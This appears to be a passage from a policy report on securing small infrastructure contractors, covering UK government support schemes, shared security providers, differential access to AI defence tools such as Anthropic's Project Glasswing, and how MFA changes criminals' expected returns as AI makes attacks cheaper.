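The government offers small firms an online readiness check and a free 30-minute consultation with an approved adviser before certification. Eligible certified firms also get free cyber insurance with a 24-hour helpline. The consultation can reveal that a portal lacks MFA, but it is too short to fix the settings on every laptop, so someone has to pay for that work.

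An infrastructure owner can pay for its contractors to get security advice. The UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026) says that companies can buy a package of adviser hours and allocate them to their suppliers. This is a practical way to fund security that mainly benefits the owner, and the owner can see that the money went on advice. Companies that sign the voluntary pledge also promise to audit which of their suppliers have Cyber Essentials certificates, though the government warns that many suppliers will need more than the certificate. British organisations can also join Early Warning, a free service that alerts them to suspicious activity on their networks and takes about five minutes to join.

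Small firms can also share a security provider. If 20 ten-person firms shared a specialist who costs $120,000 a year, each would pay $6,000. The provider would then hold administrator logins for all 20 firms, which would make it a staging target too. An owner that recommends a provider should have someone else check the provider's work.

### Early access to AI defence tools

AI can find software flaws for defenders as well as attackers, so it matters who gets the best models first. Under a proposal called differential access, AI developers would favour defenders. They would promote low-risk tools widely, give riskier ones only to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous to a very small group that would still include some defenders.

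Developers would decide which defenders get access to the tools based on how much society depends on them and how safely they can use the tools. Major software companies and security providers would come first, along with critical infrastructure operators that lack expertise. Since many of those operators can't easily use such tools themselves, developers would often work through the companies that protect them. Small businesses usually wouldn't get direct access to the riskier models.

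The invented line designer fits badly into this ranking because it is an ordinary small business by size and market share, but it has the layouts of four substations. It probably shouldn't receive a powerful hacking tool, which it would struggle to keep safe. A shared security provider could instead use the tool to check its clients, including the line designer, and infrastructure owners could tell the provider which firms to check first.

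Anthropic tried a form of early access in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software. But finding a flaw early doesn't protect a small contractor until the software's maintainer releases a fix and someone installs it. The provider does this for a cloud portal, but an update to the firm's own router may wait until someone remembers to install it. Small contractors would probably benefit more from automatic updates, and a provider to install any that aren't automatic, than from access to a better model.

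### If attacks keep getting cheaper

Whether a defence keeps working as attacks get cheaper depends on how much it cuts the criminal's expected return. Suppose a theft from the line designer would bring in $50,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds. The table uses two measured rates for MFA. The lower comes from a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, cited by Meyer and colleagues, in which extra login checks stopped 76 percent of targeted attacks.

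| Defence | Expected return per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| MFA that stops 76 percent of attacks | $1,200 |
| MFA that stops 98.56 percent | $72 |
| The same, with files worth a tenth as much | About $7 |

If an attempt costs $2,000, either kind of MFA makes the firm unprofitable to attack. At $500, only the better rate does. AI may push firms towards the worse rate, because it lets criminals tailor attacks they used to send out in bulk. That makes phishing-resistant MFA more valuable than its 9 percent advantage in past claims suggests. At $20 an attempt, even the better rate isn't enough, and the firm also has to hold less that is worth stealing.

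Deleting old files and dividing new ones therefore become more important as attacks get cheaper. Offline backups and physically switched-off OT connections also remain useful, since more attempts don't help an intruder reach a disconnected system.

Defences that rely on the attacker lacking time or knowledge, such as cryptic folder names, obscure software and hard-to-read wiring diagrams, will get weaker. Monthly updates and weekly log checks will also be too slow against intruders who finish in hours. A small firm can keep both controls useful by automating them. Updates can install themselves, and a portal can suspend an account after an unusual download until someone phones the account's owner.
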